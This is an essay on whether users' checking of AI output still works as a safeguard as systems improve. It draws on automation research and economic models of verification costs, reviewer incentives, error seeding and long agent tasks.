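# Whether Users' Calibrated Distrust Still Works as a Safeguard as AI Becomes More Capable

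## What "verify everything" asks of users

Calibrated distrust means doubting and checking an AI system's output in proportion to how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would cause. Users apply this safeguard themselves. AI companies ask for it in their help pages and customer contracts, and some laws make people responsible for overseeing AI systems. It is less clear that the safeguard keeps working as the systems become more capable.

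ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a mode called deep research. The user describes the result they want and reviews a research plan, and the system then searches, reads and returns a structured report. The report includes links to its sources "so you can verify the information", according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Giving an AI system a whole task like this, with few or no human decisions along the way, is called delegation. Suppose a bakery owner uses deep research to find out how to sell bread in a neighbouring country. The owner gets twenty pages containing 200 factual statements about customs duty, labelling law and delivery firms, and the remaining job is to check them.

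Checking, or verification, is any work that helps establish whether an output is correct and fit for use. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how people do this in everyday life: they compare a claim with a source they trust, put the question to several models, or ask a local expert. Each check takes time, effort and expertise. At three minutes a statement, the baker would need ten hours to check 200 statements.

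Now suppose that four of the 200 statements are wrong and that the baker, after checking all 200, recognises three of the errors. The detection rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that a checker recognises as wrong, is 75%. The uncaught error rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are wrong and still accepted, is one in 200, or 0.5%. It equals the system's error rate (2%) times the share of errors the baker misses (a quarter). Both factors matter equally, so if the system improves until only 1% of its statements are wrong, but the baker relaxes and misses half the errors instead of a quarter, the uncaught error rate is still 0.5%. The rate also gives a wrong delivery price the same weight as a wrong rule about declaring allergens.

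### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, defines calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is called distrust. Distrust in this sense is a fault, whereas calibrated distrust is an appropriate amount of doubt. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses "undertrust" for the fault, which avoids giving "distrust" two meanings.

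Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A baker with a Friday deadline may distrust the report and follow it anyway. Only the behaviour matters for a safeguard, so in practice calibrated trust means relying on an AI system to a degree that matches how often it is right on the task at hand. Overreliance means accepting its output more often than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats overreliance as a behaviour, typically an unintended one.

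A user can be well calibrated on average and still not know what to check. Suppose the deep research mode is right 99% of the time about delivery firms and 80% of the time about foreign labelling law, and the baker trusts all of it at about 95%. That may be close to the true average, but it gives the baker no reason to check one link before another. Selective checking also depends on what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

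*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, discusses an example from the researchers Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the system's answer, which turns out to be wrong. The person's reliance was inappropriate if judged by the outcome, but it was the right strategy. Passi and colleagues think that judging the strategy may suit generative AI better, partly because its output is often neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. But a user who follows this strategy with a very accurate system will accept nearly everything, including the rare errors, so calibrating distrust to accuracy alone does not filter them out. Calibrated distrust also considers the harm an error would do, which still gives users a reason to check when it is serious enough to justify the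 effort.

### Three policies that sound alike

Advice to "verify" can mean at least three different things in practice.

The strictest policy is to check everything. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the contract for private users of its Claude models, tells them not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy, and extends this to actions Claude takes on their behalf. Taken literally, this requires the baker to spend all ten hours checking. The policy's one real merit is that users don't need to be good at guessing where the errors are. It also has a legal function, since the same contract makes customers use the service at their own risk and, as far as the law allows, caps Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees.

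A second policy is to check selectively. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* asks users to scrutinise high-stakes advice and review the sources Claude cites. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends treating an answer as a first draft and checking important information, but also says always to verify quotations, data, technical information and references. These make up most of a research report, so following this selective rule can mean checking almost everything.

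The third policy is general doubt without checking. The user knows that AI makes mistakes but uses the answer as it stands, so the rate of uncaught errors doesn't fall. A standing notice that the system can be wrong does little to help, because it appears with every answer and doesn't indicate which ones are wrong.

Calibrated distrust requires selective checking, because the amount of checking has to vary with the risk. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines share decisions, gives a different reason for checking selectively: people are usually the bottleneck, and overseers cannot monitor every prediction, so someone has to work out when they should.

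### The case for relying on users

Users are well placed to check answers because they know their own circumstances. The baker knows that the rye loaf contains sesame and that the van is free only on Tuesdays, but may never have told the system either fact. An answer can therefore be true in general and wrong for this bakery. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) warns that advice from ChatGPT might not be right for "your situation", and testing before release cannot cover every situation.

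Users can also check any answer they read before deciding what to do with it, whereas a laboratory tests a model on a sample of tasks and a regulator sees it occasionally, if at all. Users don't need access to the model's inner workings, either. Someone who reads the labelling regulation can find a mistake in any company's product without knowing how the model came to make it.

The obvious alternative to human checking is to have AI check AI. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) gives two arguments for keeping a person involved. First, a model that checks itself cannot detect the errors it makes consistently, because it repeats them in the check. Second, even a perfect automatic check would leave open who is responsible for the result; in high-stakes fields, the paper argues, someone must understand the content and accept responsibility for its use. Better or more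 independent checkers could weaken the first argument. The second does not depend on the state of the technology, but it establishes only that a person should be answerable, not that the person will catch the error.

### What engineers learned from automation

That gap appeared in industrial plants decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where automatic controllers did the routine work while human operators monitored them and stepped in if necessary. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought for how anyone will perform them.

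Automation makes those tasks harder. Watching is difficult because even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is difficult because manual skill fades without use, and because a person who has only been watching lacks a working picture of the plant's current state. (Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to form one.) Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the plant's owners install the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough.

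*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) extends the argument to systems that write text and code. Some of it applies less well here, since the baker does not have to watch a dial for hours and can take a week over the report. But the irony about judgement still applies, because people often consult an AI system on the subjects where their own judgement is weakest.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for the two ways of relying on automation wrongly. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly after too many false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so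 lost much of their potential benefit.

Disuse matters here because more distrust is not automatically safer, even for someone who cares only about avoiding harm. By throwing the report away, the baker would lose 196 correct statements along with the four wrong ones, and whatever replaces them will contain errors of its own. Excessive doubt also leads to needless checks. Confirming delivery prices, for example, leaves less time to check allergen law.

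### Five conditions

For users' distrust to prevent harm, five things have to be true.

1. The user must know when to doubt. People can learn this from ground-truth feedback, that is, from an independent source that shows whether an answer they accepted was right. A parcel that customs sends back is feedback of this kind, but many wrong answers never come back. Even a user who does check may be misled: *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on people supervising AI agents, warns that a passed check can be weak evidence of correctness without the user realising it.

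2. The user must find checking worth its cost. What counts is the cost and benefit to the user, who may not be the one at risk. The baker spends the ten hours, while a customer with a sesame allergy bears much of the danger if the baker does not.

3. The user must be able to recognise an error on meeting it. That takes knowledge of the subject, and it takes resistance to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

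4. The user must keep that ability over time. Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill that a person once had; a newcomer who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place, which is a separate effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) accordingly distinguishes what people produce with assistance today from the ability that will be available tomorrow.

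5. The user must act before the harm is done. Bainbridge was strict about this. Where a plant can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An AI agent that sends payments or deletes files can raise the same problem in an office.

All five are necessary. For example, a food lawyer who would spot a wrong allergen rule at a glance can't protect customers if they never read the page it's on, or read it only after the bread has shipped.

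Organisations can try to support some of these conditions artificially, for example by seeding known errors among the outputs to test or reward the checker. Bainbridge considered a similar idea, raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, but rejected it, arguing that operators would then stop trusting the system.

### Four meanings of "scale"

Claims that human checking will or will not "scale" often run together four different changes.

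Errors may become rarer, which could lead users to miss a larger share of them. People tend to do this when searching for rare targets, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. Users would also have fewer chances to learn what an error looks like.

AI systems may produce more outputs, leaving the same person with more to check in the same working day. Delegated tasks may become longer, so that an early mistake is hidden by later work that depends on it, or has already had effects before anyone looks. The work may also move beyond the user's knowledge, and then more time and closer attention no longer guarantee that the user can tell whether it is correct.

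Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A new version of a model may make fewer mistakes on the same questions. An employer may have the same staff use the same model on ten times as many documents. The baker may ask about flour one day and pension law the next, with no change in the model, the length of the task or the number of answers. The changes can also offset one another, which the error rate alone doesn't show. If the share of wrong statements falls from 2% to 0.2% while the number of statements rises from 200 to 2,000, the baker still has four errors to find, but must look through ten times as many statements to find them.

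## When checking an AI's output is worth the cost

A user who knows exactly how often an AI system is wrong still has to decide whether checking its output is worthwhile. That depends on four numbers: the probability p that an output is wrong, the probability d that a check catches an error, the loss L from an undetected error, and the cost c of checking one output.

A user who doesn't check expects to lose p × L per output. A user who checks pays c, catches a share d of the errors and suffers the rest, at an expected cost of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

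p × d × L > c,

or in other words when the error rate p is above the threshold c/(dL). This treats a caught error as free to fix, ignores false alarms and assumes that the user cares only about average cost. A user who dreads one ruinous loss will check sooner.

### How a better system can let more errors through

Suppose the baker now asks an AI system one customs question per shipment. A check takes $20 worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $500. Checking is worth the cost if the chance of an error is above $20/(0.8 × $500), or 5%.

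At an error rate of 10%, the baker checks every answer. The checks miss a fifth of the errors, so 2% of answers are uncaught errors, and the expected cost is $30 per answer: $20 for the check and $10 for the errors it misses. A new version of the system then lowers the error rate to 3%. A check would still cost $20 but would now save only $12 on average, so the baker rightly stops checking. The expected cost falls from $30 to $15 per answer. But the uncaught error rate rises from 2% to 3%, because every error now goes uncaught.

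The baker has not become complacent or misjudged the system. The extra errors come from a sensible response to accurate beliefs.

The rise in uncaught errors is little cause for worry if the baker bears the whole loss, because the baker's expected cost falls whenever the error rate falls, with or without checking. The rise is also temporary if the system keeps improving. While the baker still checks, the uncaught error rate never gets below 1% (its value at the 5% threshold), and a system that is wrong less than 1% of the time does better than that without checking.

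Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same rule for readers of scientific papers and adds the option of ignoring the paper, which matters when errors are common. If a correct answer is worth $100 to the baker, checking pays only at error rates between 5% and 40%. Above 40%, too few answers pass the check to justify its cost, and the baker does better to discard them all. As checking gets more expensive, this range narrows from both ends, and it disappears at about $67 per check. The baker then either uses the answers unchecked or doesn't use them.

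The detection rate moves the threshold too. A user who would recognise only one error in ten should check only if more than 40% of outputs are wrong, so people who are bad at checking have good reason not to bother. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, estimate the detection rate of one clinician who diagnosed patients with an AI system's help, and arrive at about 9%. That number is very fragile. The system alone got 14 of 38 cases fully right and the clinician with the system got 15, so the estimate hangs on a single case. (The clinician alone got 17.)

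Real users also don't know p for the answer in front of them, and some evidence suggests they can't guess it well without help. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no uncertainty information checked wrong and right answers at statistically indistinguishable rates. When the display showed the system's uncertainty about its output, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Their checking was better targeted, but they still didn't search for about half of the wrong answers.

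Evidence on whether users respond to L is mixed. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made participants more accurate but did not significantly increase their willingness to suspend judgement. Many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they check AI output, but surveys can't settle the question because checking can be common and still miss the answers that most need it.

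### When the harm falls on someone else

The reassuring conclusion about the baker assumed that the baker bears the whole loss. Suppose each uncaught error also does $5,000 of harm to other people, such as customers with allergies. The total loss is now $5,500 per error, so checking is worthwhile for society whenever the error rate is above $20/(0.8 × $5,500), or about 0.45%. A baker who counts only the $500 still stops checking when the error rate falls below 5%.

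| Error rate | Does the baker check? | Uncaught errors | Expected cost to the baker | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2% | $30 | $100 |
| 6% | Yes | 1.2% | $26 | $60 |
| 3% | No | 3% | $15 | $150 |
| 1% | No | 1% | $5 | $50 |
| 0.3% | No | 0.3% | $1.50 | $15 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the baker stops checking and saves $15 per answer, but everyone else loses $50 more. The total cost per answer rises from $130 to $165, even though the system is more accurate. At 3%, skipping the check saves the baker $8 and costs others $120.

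The gap closes if the baker counts harm to customers as their own loss, as conscientious people often do. Legal liability for the full $5,000 would have the same effect if the baker could pay it. At an error rate of 0.3% there is no conflict, because the check isn't worth $20 even when all the harm is counted. The conflict arises between 0.45% and 5%, where the check is worth its cost overall but not to the baker, who would have to do it.

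Huang and colleagues find a similar conflict inside organisations. In their model, a worker can do a task manually, delegate it to an AI system and verify the result, or delegate it without checking. The institution has more at stake in the task's success than the worker does. Workers in the main model are rational and know how good the system is.

Their illustrative figures show how better AI can lower the quality of the work. Take a fast worker who succeeds 75% of the time by hand and can't spot AI errors. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, and doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating would save the worker that 1 unit but lose 1.4 units in expected success, so the worker keeps the task. If the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss shrinks to 0.7 units, so the worker delegates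 the whole task and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

The switch is abrupt because, in the model, each delegated task brings the same gain or loss, so the worker delegates everything or nothing. A real job mixes easy and hard tasks, and the worker would switch at different points for each. Huang and colleagues let difficulty vary in an extension of the model and still find that some workers delegate too much.

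### Paying people to keep checking

An employer can pay workers to check an AI's outputs, but the effort they put into checking is hard to observe. Employers therefore tend to pay for results, and results become a weaker sign of effort as the AI improves.

Economists had seen the problem before the current AI systems arrived. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes theoretical work by Susan Athey and co-authors in which improving an AI can hurt a firm if its people then put in less effort. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that the more reliable the AI is, the more a firm has to pay to keep a human reviewer vigilant. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

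Suppose, as in the baker's case, that a check costs $20 of effort and catches 80% of errors, and that a reviewer earns a reward R for each correct output. Most outputs are correct anyway, so if the AI's error rate is p, checking raises the chance of earning the reward by only 0.8 × p. The reviewer will check only if 0.8 × p × R is at least $20, so R must be at least $25/p. That is $250 at an error rate of 10%, $2,500 at 1% and $25,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays this reward on nearly every output, including all those that the AI got right by itself.

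No sensible firm would pay that. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may instead limit or delay their use of the better system, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests a more hopeful option, AI with predictable weak spots. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong. If the errors could be anywhere, checking isn't worthwhile under the baker's rule. But if they all fall within one recognisable tenth of the outputs, the error rate there is 10%, and checking that tenth cuts uncaught errors from 1% to 0.2% of all outputs, at an average cost of $2 per output.

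Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more general versions of the paradox. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to put in. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the last. The employer sees only whether the outputs are right, and pay can't be negative. The reviewer knows the AI's error rate and the pay rule, and maximises the expected benefit of pay minus the cost of effort.

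Their first theorem covers risk-neutral reviewers whose pay is linear in accuracy, such as a fixed reward per correct output. To keep a reviewer's effort above any fixed minimum, expected pay must be at least C/p, where the constant C depends on that minimum. The reasoning is the same as in the $25/p example.

The second theorem covers any pay rule that rewards accuracy, including bonuses for high scores and random spot checks. For a risk-neutral reviewer, expected pay must be at least a constant times log(1/p), where p is the error rate. This bound also grows without limit as p falls, but far more slowly than the linear bound. When p drops from 10% to 0.1%, this bound triples, while the linear bound rises a hundredfold.

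Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. If pay can be negative, for example, a reviewer facing a 1% error rate could receive $25 per output and owe $2,500 for each uncaught error. Checking would be just worthwhile for the reviewer, and the employer's net cost would be $20 per output, the cost of the check. This avoids the explosion in pay, but the reviewer could owe thousands of dollars after an unlucky week.

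The general theorem also assumes, less obviously, that a single pay rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by tailoring the rule to it. At an error rate of 1%, the employer could pay a bonus of about $4,420 for each batch of 100 outputs with no errors left in it. A reviewer who checks everything earns the bonus 82% of the time, against 37% for one who checks nothing, and the difference in expected pay just covers the effort of checking. Expected pay for checking everything is about $36 per output, and it stays about the same at an error rate of 0.1%, with batches of 1,000 and a bonus ten times as large. So in theory, accuracy-based pay need not grow without limit as errors become rarer. In practice, the employer would have to do the reviewer's job of finding out whether every output in the batch was right before deciding whether to pay the bonus.

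The theorems themselves don't apply to ordinary users like the baker, whom nobody pays per correct answer. But the baker bears the loss from an error directly, and that loss works like the $2,500 fine. The paid reviewer and the baker both stop checking when errors become too rare for the expected loss to justify a check. The reviewer's employer can respond by raising the fine, but the baker's loss stays at $500, which is too small to justify a check once p falls below 5%.

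### Seeding errors on purpose

As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose that employers seed errors among the real work and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The reviewer doesn't know in advance which outputs contain these errors.

The reward for effort now depends on how often the employer seeds errors and no longer on how often the AI makes them. In the simplest version of the model, where the detection rate equals the effort e and effort costs e²/2, the reviewer chooses

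e = ρ × μ(b),

where ρ is the share of outputs with seeded errors and μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus b. The AI's error rate p does not appear.

The check in the earlier example costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays the reviewer a $500 bonus for each planted error corrected, the expected bonus from checking one output is 0.05 × 0.8 × $500, or $20, which just covers the effort. The employer pays $20 per output on average, whether the AI is wrong once in a hundred outputs or once in a million. If the AI's own error rate is 1%, checking reduces uncaught errors from 1% to 0.2% of the outputs without planted errors.

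At a real error rate of 1%, paying $20 to check each output makes sense only if each uncaught error does more than $2,500 of harm. At a rate of one in a million, each would have to do more than $25 million of harm. Seeding errors gets the reviewer to check when the employer wants checks, but it doesn't make checking a nearly perfect system any cheaper. The employer must also prepare the seeded errors and remove any that the reviewer misses.

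The scheme fails if reviewers can tell seeded errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded errors. The employer can alter AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave recognisable traces, or reuse mistakes that the AI made and someone later corrected. Reused mistakes are much harder to recognise as seeded, but they become scarcer as the AI improves, and old mistakes may no longer resemble new ones.

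Yin and colleagues correctly argue that reviewers keep some incentive to check as long as they can't identify seeded errors with certainty, but that incentive may be too small to matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain seeded errors and the reviewer can recognise 45 of them at a glance, leaving five among the other 955 outputs. The expected bonus for checking one of those 955 is about $2, so the reviewer collects the 45 easy bonuses and skips the rest. The employer would have to raise the bonus to nearly $4,800 to restore the incentive.

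No one has tested this with real reviewers yet. The paper's experiments use existing survey and protein data with simulated reviewers who respond to pay exactly as the model assumes. The reported budget savings of roughly 70% to 80% show that the method works if people behave that way.

It is hard to see who would seed errors for a private user. The baker can't, because a person who plants an error knows where it is. The AI company could, but it would have to give its customers wrong answers on purpose, know the right ones, and reveal each error before anyone acted on it, for example before the baker shipped bread that relied on a wrong allergen rule. Someone would also have to fund the bonus, and people may stop trusting a system that fails on purpose, as Bainbridge objected. Seeding looks practical for organisations that control the workflow, such as data-labelling firms, but it offers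 little to someone using a chatbot at home.

### When users overestimate the system

In the cases discussed so far, users know how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when they don't know.

In the model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects. Each project takes some time to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker chooses how long to spend reviewing and correcting the result. More review makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Larger AI systems succeed more often, and the worker adjusts the review time to maximise the expected number of successes.

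If the worker judges the AI accurately, total successes rise as the AI improves. If the worker overestimates it by enough, successes first rise, then fall over some range, and can drop below what the worker would achieve alone. Successes recover once the AI is good enough to need little review. Underestimating the AI is less dangerous because successes still rise as it improves, only more slowly.

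The table shows this calculation for a worker who has 100 hours and spends one hour setting up each project. One hour of review rescues about 63% of the projects that the AI got wrong. The figures are rounded.

| AI's success rate alone | Worker's belief about it | Review hours per project | Projects | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| 26% | 26% | 0.69 | 59 | 37 | 22 |
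| 50% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 14% | 26% | 0.69 | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

In the last two rows, the overconfident worker paradoxically does worse with the better system. This worker gains a little from the weak system but stops reviewing the better one's output and gets 29 successes, fewer than the 32 possible without AI. A worker who judged the better system accurately would have had about 38.

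Qi and Wang's argument is about misperception, but the first three rows, where the worker's beliefs are perfectly accurate, are at least as important for safety. As the AI's success rate on its own improves from 0% to 50%, the worker's successes rise, but failures also rise from 15 to 50. The worker rationally accepts a lower success rate per project in exchange for doing more projects. In the model, a failure does no harm beyond the lost success. If each failure harmed other people by more than about half the value of a success, the improvement from 0% to 50% would be a net loss. Further progress reduces failures, which return to 15 once the AI alone succeeds about 85% of the time.

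*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model. Above a certain level of AI proficiency, people make no effort, and if the AI is unreliable, the loss of their effort can outweigh the AI's help. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged job applicants' maths skills from their résumés. Recruiters with a better AI assistant spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice blindly and did worse than those with a weaker one. This fits the models, but it doesn't show whether the recruiters overestimated the assistant or decided that careful reading wasn't worth the effort.

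Qi and Wang find that correcting workers' beliefs always helps the firm when workers overestimate the AI, but can reduce profit when they underestimate it slightly. The firm pays for each use of the AI and wants more review per project than workers choose to do. A little excess doubt makes workers review more, which brings them closer to what the firm wants. Excess doubt can also help when errors harm other people. If the baker has accurate beliefs but counts only the $500, they will check only when the chance of an error exceeds 5%. The baker would have to believe errors are eleven times as common as they are to check whenever a check is worth its cost to everyone.

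## How checking costs grow with volume, task length and delegation

So far, the baker has only had to decide whether to pay $20 for a check. The total cost of checking also depends on volume, task length and delegation, which all tend to grow as AI systems improve because people give better systems more and bigger tasks.

### More outputs, the same reviewers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, offers a simple model of volume. An organisation has a fixed amount of human time for checking. A program can do a share m of the checking however many outputs arrive, and people do the rest as far as their time allows. If they have time for a fraction h of that rest, the share of outputs checked is

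m + (1 − m) × h.

In Gan's example, a program checks 20% of outputs and people have time to check half of the remaining 80%, so 60% are checked. If the number of outputs doubles, the same people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%. If a program could check every output, the share would stay at 100% at any volume.

Gan derives this fall from two assumptions, that cheaper production leads to more outputs and that reviewing time doesn't grow with them, at least at first. The model leaves out errors, but they are easy to add. Suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a check of either kind catches three-quarters of the errors it covers. With 60% of outputs checked, 11 errors get through. With 2,000 outputs and 40% checked, 28 get through, so doubling the volume multiplies uncaught errors by about two and a half. To keep uncaught errors at 11, the AI's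 error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.8%.

That calculation assumes reviewers choose which outputs to check at random, which a sensible reviewer wouldn't do. If nearly all the errors fall within a recognisable 40% of outputs, reviewers who check exactly those lose very little protection when their coverage drops from 60% to 40%. The protection they provide depends on how well they choose, which the share of outputs checked doesn't measure.

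Overload can also make each check less thorough, even if the same share of work is checked. Gan notes that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept up about four reviews per paper since 2021 even as submissions grew. Gan also notes that since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident, though growing volume may not be the cause. Patent offices provide more direct evidence. Naito, in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

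Naito's own argument concerns institutions that approve applications. Suppose a review agency lets through 20 harmful products among 1,000 applications. If AI then helps companies submit three times as many applications, the agency would let through 30 harmful products among 3,000, even if better screening halved its error rate.

The arithmetic is right if the new applications are as risky as the old ones. But the public may not be worse off, since three times as many applications may also bring three times as many useful products. Naito replies that where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, the number of serious failures matters, not the rate. This value judgement is more persuasive when a drug could kill patients than when a parcel could arrive late.

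Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the total workload grows by 30% a year and reviewing capacity otherwise stays fixed, Naito calculates that doubling the capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. Naito assumes this compound growth and has not measured it. If capacity also grew by 30% a year, for instance because better tools kept speeding up reviewers, overload would never happen.

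The argument is also meant to cover institutions that accept submissions from anyone. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The office can't easily turn applicants away, and an employee whose manager sets the quota can't simply ask fewer questions, as the baker can.

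### Longer tasks

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a task, regardless of mistakes at other steps. The chance of at least one mistake in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 steps and about 63% for 100. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes per step and users respond by giving it 1,000-step tasks, the chance is again about 63%.

The formula somewhat overstates the risk of failure in ordinary work, because some errors don't matter and agents correct some of their own. Errors may also cluster, which lowers the chance that a given task contains any.

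But the formula doesn't capture how an early mistake can affect the later steps of a long task. Suppose the baker asks an agent to set up the whole export business, and at step 5 the agent misreads a table and concludes that sesame needs no allergen warning. It then designs the labels, orders 5,000 of them and fills in the product pages. Each later step may apply the wrong rule correctly, so a person who checks only those steps will find nothing to correct.

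The user can check every step or only the finished result. The table compares these two approaches for a 100-step task with a 1% error rate per step, assuming that whoever catches an error corrects it without making another.

| What the user checks | Number of checks | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 63% |
| Every step, catching 80% of errors | 100 | 18% |
| Only the result, recognising 80% of faulty results | 1 | 13% |
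| Only the result, recognising 30% of faulty results | 1 | 44% |

Checking the result once works better than making a hundred checks of the steps if the single check catches more than about 71% of faulty results. A check can reach that rate in bookkeeping, where the final balance has to match the bank statement. It usually can't for an export plan, because a plan based on a wrong allergen rule looks just like one based on the right rule.

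Even a good final check may show that something is wrong without showing which of the hundred steps caused it. A baker who can't find the fault might rerun the whole task until a result passes. With a check that recognises 80% of faulty results and never rejects a good one, about 26% of the results that finally pass would be wrong, because each rerun can produce another faulty result that the check misses. The final check may also come too late, after the printer has delivered 5,000 labels.

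A compromise is to stop the agent at intervals and check its work. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that, at a 1% error rate per step, 22 steps have an 80% chance of being free of errors. A user who wants at least that chance must therefore check every 22 steps, and a task twice as long needs twice as many checks.

The formula implies that an agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs about a tenth as many checkpoints. At an error rate of 0.1%, the stretch between checkpoints is 223 steps. The formula therefore doesn't support Liang's view that better agents won't help much because the frequency of checkpoints falls "only logarithmically with capability". Liang also assumes that each tenfold reduction in errors takes roughly the same engineering effort, in which case steady effort lengthens the stretches exponentially. The number of checkpoints rises only if tasks get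 longer faster than errors get rarer.

Making a tenth as many checks won't necessarily take a tenth of the time, because each check covers more work. Someone who looks in after 223 steps has more to catch up on than someone who looks in after 22, just as Bainbridge's plant operators had to catch up at the start of a shift.

### Handing over the whole job

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which firms delegate whole tasks to AI agents. For each task they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the outcome. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing the cost of automation down. The cost of verification is

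expert's pay × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience.

A programmer learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was wise. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as part of the cost of checking, because whoever approved the decision remains answerable for it the whole time. This makes most sense for a checker who guarantees the result, as an insurer does. By contrast, a lawyer who only reads a baker's labels charges for an hour of work, whether a mistake would surface next week or in ten years.

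Experience makes checking faster, because an expert can foresee problems. But experts are scarce, and their pay may rise faster than their speed. If a lawyer with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

In the model, a firm uses an agent whenever the agent is cheaper than a worker, and verifies the work only if verification fits its budget. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use agents even when it doesn't. Such a firm may bear little of the harm, like the baker who counted $500 of a $5,500 loss. The harm may also take years to appear, and short-term measures such as quarterly results can look healthy until then. They expect firms to keep paying experts where liability or regulation makes failure expensive, as in health care and finance, but think that even there reviewers will have to rely on samples as the volume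 of work grows.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The formula for the cost of automating a task includes computing power, but the formula for the cost of verifying one does not, so more computing power lowers only the cost of automation. Catalini and colleagues derive from this that, with enough computing power, agents will do every task while people can still afford to verify only some of them. They also consider letting AI check the work, which would make the cost of verification fall with computing power too and seems to close the gap. Their warning still holds because they assume that AI checkers share many of the AI workers' blind spots. If those shared blind spots mattered little, or if AI could help people judge work faster, the model's conclusion would be much less worrying.

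Liang's main argument is about human effort in general, including checking. A task consists of many decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what the user wants. The user has to specify the work, check it, correct it and divide it into manageable pieces. Liang assumes that each of these efforts grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so their total does too. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping".

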